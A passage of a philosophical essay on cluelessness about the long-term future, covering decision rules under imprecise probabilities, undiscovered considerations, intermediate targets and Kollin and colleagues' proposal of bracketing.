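Greaves considers several rules for such cases. Under a liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some other act is better on every reasonable probability, so the donor may do either. Under a restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no other act is better on any reasonable probability, so the donor may do neither. A small extra benefit doesn't change either result. If the nets were worth another 5 points, their range would be −55 to 20, which still includes 6.

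The rules for robust choice don't give an appealing answer either. Granting the wish has the better worst case, 6 against −60, and the smaller maximum regret, 9 against 66. The rules favour granting it because the example assumes that doing so has no disputed effects on the future. If people applied these rules generally, they could end up preferring whatever seems to matter least.

Growth could replace the nets in this example, since it has clear benefits for people in the near future and disputed effects on the risk of catastrophe. Measures meant to increase safety can also backfire. Kollin and colleagues cite Simon Friederich's examples: cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, research on new viruses might help someone make a weapon, and public warnings might give dangerous people ideas.

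An intermediate target is meant to let a society act well without first working out what the best future looks like. But to choose one, we still have to believe that it makes the long-run future better on balance. If we are clueless about that, adopting a target only replaces the question of what the best future looks like with the question of which targets improve the future.

### The considerations nobody has thought of

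People can at least argue about population growth and deterrence, but they are probably unaware of some effects that matter more. An analyst can add a "catchall" to the list of futures for everything nobody has thought of, but Kollin and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to decide how probable it is. Judging how good or bad those unknown futures would be is just as hard.

This worry has precedent, since the debate about growth and catastrophe has already changed direction several times. People considered the benefits of wealth, then the dangers of new technology, then the risk of lingering at a dangerous stage, and then the risk of hurrying through it. Someone who stopped at any of these points could have felt confident in their conclusion.

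Suppose five important considerations remain undiscovered and each has a 20% chance of reversing the verdict. The chance that today's verdict agrees with the final one is then

½ + ½ × (1 − 2 × 0.2)⁵ ≈ 54%.

This is still better than a coin toss, and a small advantage can justify action when the stakes are high. But the calculation assumes that each new consideration is equally likely to reverse either verdict. People may tend to notice the arguments for their favourite projects first, though nobody has a good estimate of this bias. If they do, most of the undiscovered arguments could point the other way, and today's verdict could be worse than a coin toss.

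Not everyone accepts that our ignorance is so deep. Greaves leaves open the possibility that each of us should settle on a single probability and act on it. Kollin and colleagues quote Greaves and MacAskill as doubting that any plausible imprecision would undermine the case for giving priority to the far future, but think this is overconfident. The dispute matters because someone with a single probability of 54% has a reason to act, while someone who considers everything from 40% to 60% reasonable does not.

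### What might still guide a choice

Building general capacity is the most natural way to prepare for unforeseen problems. A society with good laboratories, honest statistics and the ability to coordinate can respond to a disease that nobody predicted. Its people will also know more than we do about which actions help. But capacity can also serve bad aims and create unforeseen problems. Scientific research made it possible to eradicate smallpox, but also to build nuclear weapons. These benefits are a stronger argument for building the capacity to notice and correct mistakes than for building capacity in general, although even that doesn't help with a mistake that happens only once.

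Another way to choose targets is to ask which simple strategies would have served people well in the past. Brian Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800, who could not have foreseen computers or nuclear weapons but might have guessed correctly that peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and institutions that benefit everyone were worth promoting. If these strategies would have worked for someone who knew so little about the future, they may also work for us.

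This is some evidence for MacAskill's conditions for steering, but it covers only two centuries on one planet, and we are judging the results by our own values. It is also easy to pick out the successful targets in hindsight. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and missed the importance of science.

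The lack of feedback makes such rules hard to improve. Lempert and colleagues describe experienced fire chiefs who quickly recognise what kind of fire they are facing and choose a suitable response. The chiefs can trust this skill because they have fought many fires and seen how each one ended. Nobody can test a rule for steering civilisation in this way, so a bad one could stay in use undetected for a long time.

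Some people would focus instead on events with lasting and fairly clear effects, such as extinction, because later events are less likely to cancel those effects. Kollin and colleagues reply that knowing an event would be bad doesn't tell us which of our actions would prevent it, as Friederich's examples show. That reply is strong against complicated geopolitical plans but weaker against watching for asteroids, where only a few steps connect the action to preventing the danger and people can test most of them.

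Kollin and colleagues propose bracketing, which means setting aside the effects we are clueless about and deciding based on the rest. In the donation example, we don't know which choice is better for future generations, so we leave out the effects on them, and the nets come out ahead by 10 to 1.

The simplest version, bottom-up bracketing, excludes each person for whom the better option is unclear. This can lead us to choose an option that is certain to produce much less total benefit. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 unit of benefit and gives 10 to either Ben or Cat, but we have no idea which. Option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Ben and Cat would get nothing under A. Either option might be better for Ben, and the same is true for Cat, so we exclude both and choose A because it is better for Ann, even though A produces only 11 units in total and B produces 20.

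Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing, which looks for the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. Here the comparison is clear for all three people together, so the method selects B. In the donation example, the largest such group is the two children, so the method still selects the nets.

Even this version can produce a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, because different comparisons leave out different people. Someone who started with A and followed the ranking one step at a time might give up a little at each step to exchange A for C, C for B and B for A, and end up with a slightly worse version of A. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by first ruling out any plan that is clearly worse overall and bracketing only among those that remain. They admit that their solution may not always recommend gathering useful information.

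How we divide up the beneficiaries could also change the verdict. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) presents the simpler version of bracketing as centred on persons, but our choices affect which people will ever be born. Kollin and colleagues suggest that regions of space and time may suit the long-term future better.

Bracketing is awkward for choosing intermediate targets because it usually leaves out the far future, and so favours acts with clear benefits soon. A society could still aim for less poverty, fewer wars and better protection against disease, but the reason would be to help people in the coming decades, not to get on track for a near-best future. Targets whose main benefits lie centuries away, such as rules for dividing up other star systems, would lose most of their support.

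A commenter in the forum discussion *Bracketing cluelessness* points out that unawareness can be a problem in the near term too. If an act affects people through complicated or unfamiliar processes, we may be unable to say whether it helps even the people we decided to count, so the case for some near-term targets might also fail. Measles vaccination clearly helps the children who receive it, but we might not be able to tell whether redesigning a country's system of government would help its people.
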